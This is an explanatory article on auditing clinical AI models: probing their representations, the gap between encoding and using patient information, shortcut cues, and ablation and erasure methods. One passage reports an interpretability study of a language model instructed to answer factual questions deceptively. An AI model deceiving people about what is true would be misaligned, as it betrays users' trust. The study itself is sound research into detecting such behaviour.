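# Auditing whether clinical AI models use the clinical information they encode

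## Encoding information and using it

Clinical AI models take a medical image, a clinical note or both, and return a diagnosis, a risk score or a written answer. Most are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers fit the weights to large collections of past cases and don't specify which signs of disease the network should look for. An auditor who wants to know what a diagnosis is based on therefore has to test separately what information about the patient the model holds internally and which of that information its output depends on.

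Research on race in chest X-rays illustrates the difference between encoding information and using it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the X-ray alone, a task that radiologists generally think impossible. On X-rays from outside datasets, the networks reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.91 to 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The group could also predict race from the internal activity of networks trained only to detect disease. The study did not settle whether such a network would give a different diagnosis if the patient's race were different and the state of the lungs the same. Gichoya and colleagues wrote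 that the ability to predict race "is itself not the issue of importance", yet they also suggested that models appear to make use of race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argued that a model's encoding of race does not imply that the model uses it.

### From a scan or a note to an output

An X-ray enters an image classifier as a grid of brightness values. The network passes the grid through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is the model's representation of that input, also known as a hidden state. In DenseNet-121, the network design that Glocker and colleagues mainly studied, the second-to-last layer produces 1,024 numbers per image. For each disease, the final layer multiplies each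 of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The diagnosis can depend on the image only through those 1,024 numbers, but the final layer can leave much of the information in them unused. The numbers also have no labels, such as "age" or "fluid on the lung", to show what they represent.

A threshold turns a score into a decision, and cases that score above it count as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies as positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as negative. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for example, the language model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of 144 clinical hazards, a sensitivity of 0.451, with a specificity of 0.844. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, while AUROC does not depend on the choice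 of threshold.

A language model processes a clinical note in much the same way. It splits the note into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a list of numbers, and revises the lists layer by layer using the surrounding text. From the list at the last token it computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A note therefore has many representations, one per token per layer, and a researcher has to choose among them. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses the list at the final token of a medical claim, at every layer. The strength of the evidence for the claim can be recovered from those lists, but not from the grades the models state when asked.

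Whether a model appears to encode a case's urgency can depend heavily on the token position examined, so any claim that a model "knows" a case is urgent needs to specify the position. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports that the information encoded in a Qwen model at the case description distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999 or higher). At the token where the model commits to an answer, the AUROC was 0.525 under one answer format and 0.485 under another, which is about chance.

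### Encode and use

A model encodes a piece of information if someone can recover it from the model's representations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a frozen model's representations. The property is decodable if the probe performs better than chance and suitable baselines.

A model uses a piece of information if changing that information alone, inside the model or in its input, changes the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies this idea by removing a property from the representation and measuring the effect on the main task. Most of the practical difficulty is in changing nothing else. Replacing an old patient's X-ray with a young patient's changes the apparent age, but also the bones, the heart and the likelihood of disease, so a different output would not show which of these mattered.

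Models can encode information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from these networks with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained on sentences of mixed tense.

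### Relevant or irrelevant, used or unused

A piece of information may or may not affect a model's diagnosis, and whether it should is a clinical judgement. This gives four possible cases.

| Information | Clinical example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and used | The visible edge of a collapsed lung raises the model's score for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) | The model misses patients in whom the sign is faint or a poor image hides it |
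| Relevant and unused | A language model encodes that a note describes an emergency and recommends a routine appointment | Treatment comes late |
| Irrelevant and used | A chest drain, the tube that treats a pneumothorax, raises the score | The model misses patients whom nobody has treated yet |
| Irrelevant and unused | A probe can read race from the representation, but changing race alone leaves the diagnosis as it was | None to the diagnosis; later retraining may bring the information into use |

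The drain is the standard example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularised the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each. It performed well until it was tested on scans from new hospitals. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier network that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A drain shortcut would produce such a gap, but the gap is not quite proof of one, since a lung collapse bad enough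 to need a drain may also be easier to see. Shortcuts can be unfair as well as inaccurate. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), they often rely on sensitive attributes.

Failure to use relevant information gets less attention, perhaps because the resulting errors look like ordinary gaps in the model's knowledge. A related failure is answering when the relevant information is missing. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the main skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), for a diagnosis. It did not abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion might still influence the answer when it is visible, but a fluent diagnosis does not show that the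 model had evidence for it.

Some encoded information is hard to classify as either a shortcut or a real sign of disease. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Sharma (2026) points out in *Shortcut or Overlap?* that a glaucoma model may get worse for either of two reasons when an auditor removes age from its representation. The model may have been relying on how old the eye looked, which is a shortcut, or removing age may also have removed real signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of age.

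### How two tasks can be related

Glocker and colleagues describe three relations between a main task, such as detecting disease, and a secondary one, such as predicting race. They illustrate these relations with points that differ in colour and shape, and each point is described by two features.

- **Unrelated tasks.** Colour depends on one feature and shape on the other. A model trained on colour needs only the colour feature, and from that feature nobody can recover shape.
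- **Shared features, separate outputs.** Both tasks need both features but weight them differently. A probe can recover shape perfectly from the features of a colour model, although shape plays no part in deciding colour.
- **Shared features and shared outputs.** Colour and shape go together in the data, so that solving one task largely solves the other. A model trained for either may be relying on both.

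A successful probe rules out the unrelated case but does not distinguish between the other two. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

A model can encode an attribute perfectly without using it. Suppose a representation has two entries, (x1, x2), the disease score is x1 + x2, and the attribute (say, which of two groups the patient belongs to) is the sign of x1 − x2. A probe that computes x1 − x2 gets the attribute right for every patient. But changing a patient's representation from (3, 1) to (1, 3) changes x1 − x2 from 2 to −2, which flips the attribute, and leaves the score at 4.

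If the representation stays the same but the disease score becomes 2·x1, the same move from (3, 1) to (1, 3) lowers the score from 6 to 2. With a threshold of 5, the patient goes from diseased to healthy only because the group changed. The probe's result is identical in both models, since the probe takes only (x1, x2) as input and the models differ in their final layer. For any score of the form w1·x1 + w2·x2, this move changes the score by 2·(w2 − w1), which is zero only when the two weights are equal. The new score, 2·x1, equals (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which is the old disease score plus the quantity that encodes the attribute.

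In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one patient characteristic at a time from the representations of six models, retrained a simple classifier on what was left, and recorded the loss in AUROC for chest findings. Sex was the most strongly encoded characteristic, with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for chest findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it produced the largest loss, 0.018. The method removes only information that a linear formula can pick up, and Kim and colleagues present the loss as an association, not as proof of cause.

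Encoded information can still be harmful. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased age, sex and race from the representations of BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image model. Before the erasure, a classifier built on these representations mislabeled sick patients as healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were in the largest age group. Erasure cut that gap from 0.167 to 0.054.

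### Why held-out accuracy cannot tell the cases apart

Developers normally check a model on held-out data, cases they set aside before training. These cases usually come from the same hospitals as the training cases, so they contain the same coincidences. Consider the two scoring rules again, with a threshold of 5, and suppose that every held-out patient with the disease happens to have the positive attribute.

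| Patient | (x1, x2) | Attribute | Score x1 + x2 | Score 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, diseased | (5, 3) | positive | 8 | 10 |
| Held-out, diseased | (4, 2) | positive | 6 | 8 |
| Held-out, healthy | (1, 2) | negative | 3 | 2 |
| Held-out, healthy | (0, 1) | negative | 1 | 0 |
| New hospital, diseased | (2, 4) | negative | 6 | 4 |
| New hospital, healthy | (3, 0) | positive | 3 | 6 |

Both rules have a sensitivity, specificity and AUROC of 1.0 on the four held-out patients. At the new hospital, x1 + x2 still classifies both patients correctly, while 2·x1 classifies the sick patient as healthy and the healthy patient as sick.

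Statistical measures of use have the same problem when computed on the same held-out patients. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines the information a model uses as the mutual information between the true value and the output (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other), and divides it by the mutual information between the true value and the representation. The ratio, which ranges from 0 to 1, suits questions where the output is supposed to state the value, such as whether a case is urgent. For the attribute in the four held-out patients, the ratio is 1 for both rules because the attribute can be inferred from either rule's diagnosis, even though the rule x1 + x2 does not use it.

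Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It could have used shape, the number of white pixels or position in the frame to classify the training pictures and any test pictures drawn in the same way. The network had learned position, but this became clear only when the stars and moons were moved. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same problem in medical imaging and in risk prediction from health records, where one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently once deployed.

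Sharma found that further training a retinal model on a small glaucoma dataset left its AUROC nearly unchanged, at 0.83 to 0.84, but raised the correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The two versions would have seemed equivalent if compared only on AUROC.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays, deliberately built so that half show both a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and a chest drain and half show neither. On any test set built the same way, a model that detects drains would score the same as one that detects pneumothorax. The researchers therefore test on 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and report accuracy for the group on which the model does worst.

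## Probes and what they can show

Auditors usually use probes to find out what a model's representations contain, because held-out accuracy does not show this. Probing began in research on language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, traces its spread to papers from 2015 to 2018 that tried to extract grammatical categories or sentence length from a layer's activity. A probe needs only labelled cases and access to the model's internal numbers, so an auditor can test many properties without retraining the clinical model.

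### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chest X-ray model encodes the presence of a drain. The steps would be much the same for a model that reads clinical notes.

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay as they are and only the probe learns.
2. Run every case through the model once and save the representation at each layer. In a text model the auditor also has to choose a token. Many image models divide the picture into square patches, compute a list of numbers for each patch, and add one list that summarises the whole image, so there the auditor has to choose between the summary and the patches.
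3. Divide the cases into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. Rescale each number in the representation to a common mean and spread, using only the training cases to work out the scaling.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training cases, once per layer.
5. Compare the layers on the validation cases and keep the best.
6. Compute the AUROC of that layer's probe on the test cases, which have played no part until now.

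For a property that is either present or absent, the probe computes a probability from the representation h:

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. If h is (2, 1), w is (0.8, −0.5) and b is 0.1, then w·h + b is 1.2 and the probability is 0.77. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise

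−Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training cases, and y is 1 for a case with the property and 0 for a case without it. The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the right answer. The last term, a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights, penalises large weights. This is called regularisation. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried four penalty strengths and chose between them by repeatedly holding back a fifth of the training set, without using the test set.

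The penalty affects what a probe picks up as well as how well it predicts. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for linear probes that predict a quantity, such as a year. They break the representation down into directions that vary independently of one another across the cases. With n training cases, the probe's weight on each direction is

covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

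One direction might have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the almost constant direction dominates the probe. Setting λ/n to 0.1 changes the weights to 0.24 and 0.01.

### How a high score can mislead

A probe is a trained classifier, so given enough examples it may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. Their control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. A probe can solve this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its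 accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo despite being slightly higher. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points), perhaps because probes can identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

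Other researchers soon disputed how to build such a control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that giving each word a fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a fairly trivial task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a different measure, which accounts for both a probe's accuracy and how complex it must be to extract a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the representations came from a randomly initialised model, so a control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks are still used. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, define decodability as the score on the real task minus the score on a control task,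 and measure it for 12 properties of language.

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels among the cases before fitting the probe. This shows how the whole procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the cases' content. The probe's AUROC on test cases should fall to about 0.5. Shuffling is a weaker check on memorisation than a control task, because nothing the probe memorises about one case helps it predict another case's label.

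Auditors can test whether training contributed to a probe's result by running the probe on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. A probe may still recover a good deal from such a network, because random weights pass on a scrambled version of the input. Hewitt and Liang credit this type of baseline to Zhang and Bowman, who used it in 2018. If a probe could detect a chest drain equally well from the untrained network, its accuracy would reflect how visible drains are and show little about what the model had learned.

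Labels can also be confounded with the source of the cases. If most positive X-rays come from one hospital, a probe may detect that hospital's scanner. If strong medical claims come from guidelines and weak ones from trial abstracts, it may detect the writing style. None of the controls so far would catch this, because the link between label and source is real within the dataset. An auditor can fit a classifier to word counts, or to raw pixels for images, and check whether the probe outperforms it. Fitting the probe within a single source removes the confound, and testing it on a dataset where label and source are linked differently can also do so.

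Choosing the best layer on the test set also inflates the score. With 50 positive and 50 negative test cases, the AUROC of a layer that contains no information varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If 30 such layers varied independently, the best of them would score about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the auditor can eliminate it only by choosing the layer on validation data.

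### Probing for the strength of clinical evidence

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh ran several of these controls on one clinical property, the strength of the evidence for a medical claim. This is different from whether the claim is true, since later trials have overturned practices that doctors adopted on apparently good evidence. The study collected 45,134 short claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of the claims have a grade for the strength of their evidence (high, moderate, low or very low).

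Few of the grades come from clinicians. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national recommendations on screening and prevention, supplied 122 graded claims, and a sister body for community health programmes supplied 224. Another 395 describe medical reversals, practices that were standard until a trial overturned them, and each has the grade its evidence seemed to merit before that trial. The remaining 19,870 claims, 96% of the total, come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of trial reports. For these claims, "evidence strength" depends on how a trial's risk of bias, as estimated by software, compares with that of the other trials. The study graded the evidence moderate for the quarter of trials with the lowest risk, low for the middle half and very low for the quarter with the highest risk.

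Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open-weight language models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training and four had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. For each model, he fitted a regularised logistic probe at every layer on 14,425 graded claims, used another 3,093 claims to choose a layer, and tested the probe on a final 3,093. Because the claims had four grades, the AUROC is the average of four comparisons, each between one grade and the rest. The median AUROC across models was 0.718, with a range of 0.695 to 0.757. Scores rose through roughly the first third of the layers and then stayed level, so the choice among the later layers mattered little.

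AUROC did not increase with model size. Among the six sizes of Qwen3, the smallest model had the highest AUROC (0.757) and the 14-billion-parameter model had the lowest (0.704). The reasoning models did slightly worse than the others, and medical training had no reliable effect.

The study also asked the models to grade each claim in words. It excluded models that ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade, which left 16. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four grades. Showing each model eight worked examples did not raise the median, which was then 21.8%. The probes reached about 47% on the same claims.

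These accuracies make the gap look clearer than it is. A rule that graded every claim "low" would be right for 48.5% of the test claims, which is better than the typical probe. Rank correlation, which measures whether better-supported claims get higher grades, is a fairer measure. Its median was 0.342 for the probes and −0.034 for the models' stated grades (0.075 with examples), so the probes recovered some of the ordering, while the stated grades reflected almost none of it.

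The comparison is still uneven because the probes were trained on 14,425 graded claims, whereas the models were given at most eight and were not told that "moderate" meant the best quarter of a trial database. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or further training might narrow the gap.

### What the controls found

| Test | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the representations | 0.718 |
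| Same probe, shuffled labels | 0.448 |
| Word counts, no language model | 0.789 |
| Probe within a single source | 0.599 |
| Probe on clinical topics left out of training | 0.580 |
| Probe on a grading system left out of training | 0.520 |

Shuffling the labels brought the score down to about chance, so the probes were detecting a real signal, but most of that signal was vocabulary. A classifier that counted words and word fragments, giving less weight to common ones, outperformed the probes on all 22 models. Combining the representations with the word-count score gave a lower AUROC than word counts alone for every model.

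Tayebi Arasteh then compared how often each method correctly ranked pairs of claims with different grades. Word counts were correct 8 to 9 percentage points more often, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. Pairs with almost identical wording and different grades would have been the most informative, but the corpus had hardly any.

A classifier could learn to grade long texts containing the word "reversal" as high without learning anything about evidence. Reversals account for 395 of the corpus's 513 high-grade claims, and their median length is 130 words, compared with 22 for the claims from Trialstreamer. The one reversal that the study prints in full, about locked pesticide boxes in rural Sri Lanka, ends "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning."

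However, the probes detected more than surface features of the text. They beat a classifier built on claim length, hedging words and word frequency by 0.113, and they stayed above chance within a single source, where differences in style between sources cannot help.

The probes' AUROC on new topics varied widely: it was 0.387 for excessive alcohol use, which is worse than guessing, and 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. The study attributes such high values to topics whose claims all come from one source with one pattern of grades, so a probe can score well by recognising the source alone. When the probes were trained on two grading systems and tested on the third, their median AUROC was 0.520, no better than the 0.531 obtained with shuffled labels. An attempt to remove source information from the representations and retest the probes gave no stable result.

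### Evidence strength and truth

A separate set of tests checked whether the probes were detecting the truth of a claim rather than its grade. Grade and truth are correlated in the original corpus, and the direction that predicted grade there also predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.842. Tayebi Arasteh therefore assembled a balanced set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade (2,000 of each at low and 117 of each at high). On this set, the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.504. The truth direction had almost no correlation with grade.

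The grade probes therefore detect something other than truth. The study also found that the two directions are perpendicular, but this adds little evidence, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The balanced set does less to show that the models represent evidence strength itself. The probes separated high from low grades in this set almost perfectly (0.999), very probably because the two grades came from different sources. High-grade claims were mostly recommendations and reversals, while nearly all the low-grade claims stated a single trial's result, and the study had assigned their grade by rule.

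The high-grade claims could not be used to study truth either. The true ones were recommendations and the false ones were reversals, so a probe could separate them by source alone. Some labels are also odd. The pesticide claim, for example, is labeled false because the practice failed, although its text correctly reports that failure. Among low-grade claims alone, a truth probe reached a median of 0.585, but the test set had only 34 claims.

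### What it means to encode evidence strength

A language model computes its representation of a claim from the claim's text, so the representation cannot contain information about the grade that the text lacks. But it can make that information easier to extract. For example, a model might have learned in training that some treatments have many large trials behind them, and a linear probe could then pick up a judgement that word counts miss. Comparing the probe with a word-count baseline is therefore important, and a probe that does worse than the baseline is a serious negative result.

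The weakest reading of "the model encodes evidence strength" is that the representation preserves wording that correlates with the grade in one collection of claims. The study supports this reading for all 22 models, but it would be true of almost any network that keeps track of the words it has processed. It may also explain why the smallest model did best, since Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to surface word statistics, which a linear probe can pick up directly.

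In a stronger sense, the model would have an internal estimate of how well supported a claim is. Such an estimate should carry over to new topics and to another body's grading system, but nothing the probes found did so reliably. It should also help rank claims after adjusting for vocabulary, but the remaining correlation was 0.114 and was not statistically significant in any model. A small signal beyond vocabulary is still possible, and testing for it would require rewording claims to break the link between grade and phrasing.

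The weak sense may be enough for practical purposes. The study trained a second set of probes to flag claims with low or very low grades, with a median AUROC of 0.692. An ordinary text classifier does about as well, so a hospital could flag such claims without access to the model's internals. The flags would probably be unreliable on topics or grading systems that the classifier had not been trained on.

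### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe gives the same result whatever the later layers do with the representation, as the scoring rules x1 + x2 and 2·x1 illustrated. Barez and colleagues note that a representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. They also note that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech.

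Emneby and colleagues show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. They fitted probes for people's year of birth to Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". A probe with no penalty had a much smaller error than a penalised one (0.067 against 0.251, where always predicting the average year would give 1). For each probe, they then replaced the value along its direction in one person's representation with the value from another person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's. Replacing the value along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error in this test from 13.7 to 7.1, while doing the same with the unpenalised probe's direction left it at 13.7.

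So the probe that predicted better had found a direction the model barely used. Emneby and colleagues evaluated both probes on the data they had fitted them to, and picked the penalty that did best in the swapping test. Their result shows what a suitable penalty can achieve, but one chosen by predictive accuracy, as is usual, might do less well.

Even a probe whose direction affects the model's output can give most of its weight to features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for whether a factual statement is true, in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features out of many. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and separately by how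 sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in that feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

The group then removed features and counted how often the answer switched between "true" and "false". Removing features that were on both lists switched 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. When the group ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the first figures overstate the difference. Choosing the probe's features by how active they were, as well as by how closely they aligned with its direction, raised the share of switched answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. A probe can help to locate information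 that the model uses, but its weights alone are a poor guide to where that information is.

Tayebi Arasteh tried a similar intervention in six of his models, adding the evidence-grade direction to each model's representation while it was writing. This shifted the certainty the models expressed no more than adding a random direction did. He draws no causal conclusion from this, and the lack of an effect from one direction does not prove that the models don't use the information.

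Some audits need only establish that a model encodes certain information, for instance when the concern is that its representations would disclose a patient's sensitive attributes. Barez and colleagues consider probing suitable for this purpose and for generating hypotheses about what information a model might use. Testing those hypotheses requires an intervention, such as erasing that information from the model's representations.

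### What a linear probe misses

A low score is also inconclusive. Suppose a representation has two entries, and a finding is present when they have the same sign, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe's AUROC on these four cases is exactly 0.5, whatever weights it gives the two entries. But the next layer of a network could add the entries and take the absolute value of the sum, which gives 2 when the finding is present and 0 when it is absent. The diagnosis could then depend entirely on information that the probe missed.

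Muthyala and colleagues found that chest X-rays can contain information that a nonlinear network can extract but a linear classifier cannot. They blurred a patch 8 pixels wide in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and trained classifiers to tell the altered images from the originals. A linear classifier that received only the pixels around the patch scored 0.498, while a nonlinear network trained on the same pixels scored 0.983 on one of the datasets.

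A probe's result depends as much on which part of the model is probed as on the type of probe. The group tested five image models, and linear probes on each model's summary of the whole image also stayed at chance for these blurs. Across six types of alteration and three datasets, probes on the patches that overlapped an alteration reached at least 0.99 wherever the summary probe was at or near chance. For real calcifications, nodules and masses, the patch probes scored at least 0.899 with every model. These probes were applied at known lesion locations, which a model in use would have to find. Even so, an auditor who had probed only the summary might have concluded that the models discard information about small lesions, when the patches still contained it and any later component that used the patches could act on it.

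*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines a network trained to count objects. Probes could recover little about the count from the middle-layer representations of the objects, yet transplanting those representations from one image to another changed the network's answer.

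## Ablating, erasing and steering information inside a model

An auditor intervenes on a model by changing its internal numbers while it processes a case, letting the remaining layers finish the calculation, and comparing the result with the original output. Ablation switches off a component, erasure removes a direction from a representation, steering adds one, and activation patching copies numbers from one case into another. All four require access to the model's internals, which the developer of a commercial product may not give.

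Almost any large disturbance will change a model's output, so each of these tests needs a random disturbance of similar size for comparison. The auditor also has to check that the model still works. In experiments with a truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues interpreted switched answers only while the model kept answering "true" or "false". They also confirmed that removing the features shared by the probe and the model shortened the representation by only 5.7% on average. An intervention can also change answers without improving accuracy, as happened in one of their tests, where 86 answers switched from "true" to "false" and only 4 switched the other way.

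### Ablating a component

Most language models and many image models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head gives every word or image patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses the weighted average of their contents to update that position's representation.

Let a(x) be a head's output for case x and f(x) the model's score. Zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with ā, the head's average output over many cases, and the effect on case x is

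f(x) − f(x with a(x) replaced by ā)

Suppose a head adds 5.4 to the score when an X-ray has text in the corner and 5.0 when it doesn't, and half of the X-rays have text. Zero ablation lowers every score by at least 5, which could change many diagnoses, although the text accounts for only 0.4. Mean ablation sets the contribution to 5.2 for every X-ray, so it removes only the part that varies between X-rays.

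The control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. If ablating the selected head has a larger effect than the control, mainly in cases that contain the cue, the output depends on that head. If ablating it has no effect, the model doesn't need that head in these cases, but it may still use the cue, because other heads may carry the same information.

### Corner text in chest X-rays

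Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) reported a null result of this kind in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. X-rays often have text stamped in a corner, such as a hospital label, which a model could use as a shortcut. They examined ViT-Base/16, a transformer with 144 attention heads that divides each image into 196 patches. On the first X-ray they looked at, one head in layer 8 put 0.346 of its attention weight on a single patch of corner text, compared with 0.005 per patch if the weight were spread evenly.

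An X-ray counted as affected if the head gave the top-left corner more than twice the average weight it gave the central region, where the lungs are. This was true of 123 of 200 X-rays (62%). Painting over the corner with realistic texture raised the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 in affected images and hardly changed it in the others (a factor of 0.99), so the text there does influence where this head attends.

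To see whether the head influences diagnosis, Muhumuza and Kalenzi ablated it in a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into five classes. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.340). When they zeroed two more heads along with it, the diagnosis changed in 9.8% of affected images and 11.7% of the others, again not a significant difference (p = 0.532). Ablating the first head also had no specific effect in a second classifier trained on different X-rays.

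Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the encoding is redundant, with so many components representing the text that the network can lose three and still use it. They think the painting experiment rules out the possibility that the signal is unimportant. But that experiment measured attention, not diagnosis. The classifier may encode the text without using it, which would produce the same null result.

Some details of the study favour this second reading. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the head in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so the head can't have learned to attend to corner text because the text predicts disease. It seems to respond to strong local contrast. The behaviour persisted in 121 of the 123 affected images after the whole network was trained further on 200 X-rays. They think this training reinforced a useful shortcut, but training would also tend to leave a head unchanged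 if it made no difference to the diagnosis.

The ablation was not a strong test. The study does not report ablating random heads. It selected the two extra heads for their narrow focus and does not report whether they attend to corner text. With 123 and 77 images in the two groups, the test could also have missed a true difference of about five percentage points.

The most direct test would be to run the painted-over X-rays through the diagnostic classifier. If painting over the text changed diagnoses more than painting over an equally large area without text, the classifier must be using the text, and the failed ablations would point to redundancy. If the diagnoses didn't change, the text is probably unused. Muhumuza and Kalenzi instead propose training matched classifiers on X-rays with and without annotations. This would show whether annotations affect what a classifier learns, if some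 of the test X-rays have text associated with the wrong diagnosis.

### Erasing a direction

Erasure targets information, wherever in the layer it comes from. If v is a direction of length 1, then v·h measures how far the representation h extends along it, and

h′ = h − (v·h)v

is the representation without that part. In the earlier example with two entries, the attribute was the sign of x1 − x2, so v is (1, −1)/√2. Erasure turns (3, 1) into (2, 2), and it turns (1, 3) into (2, 2) as well, so the attribute is gone. The score x1 + x2 stays at 4. The score 2·x1 falls from 6 to 4 for the first patient, which takes it below the threshold of 5.

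One projection is often not enough, because a new probe may recover the property from what is left. Iterative projection, the method behind *Amnesic Probing*, fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to the remainder, and repeats until the probes do no better than chance. Each round may also remove other information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an alternative called RLACE, which trains a linear predictor of the property and a projection against each other, with a limit on how many directions the projection can remove.

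*LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated rounds with a single formula:

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. P then picks out the part linearly related to the property, which lies along a single direction if the property is yes-or-no. Finally, the formula undoes the rescaling of this part and subtracts it from h.

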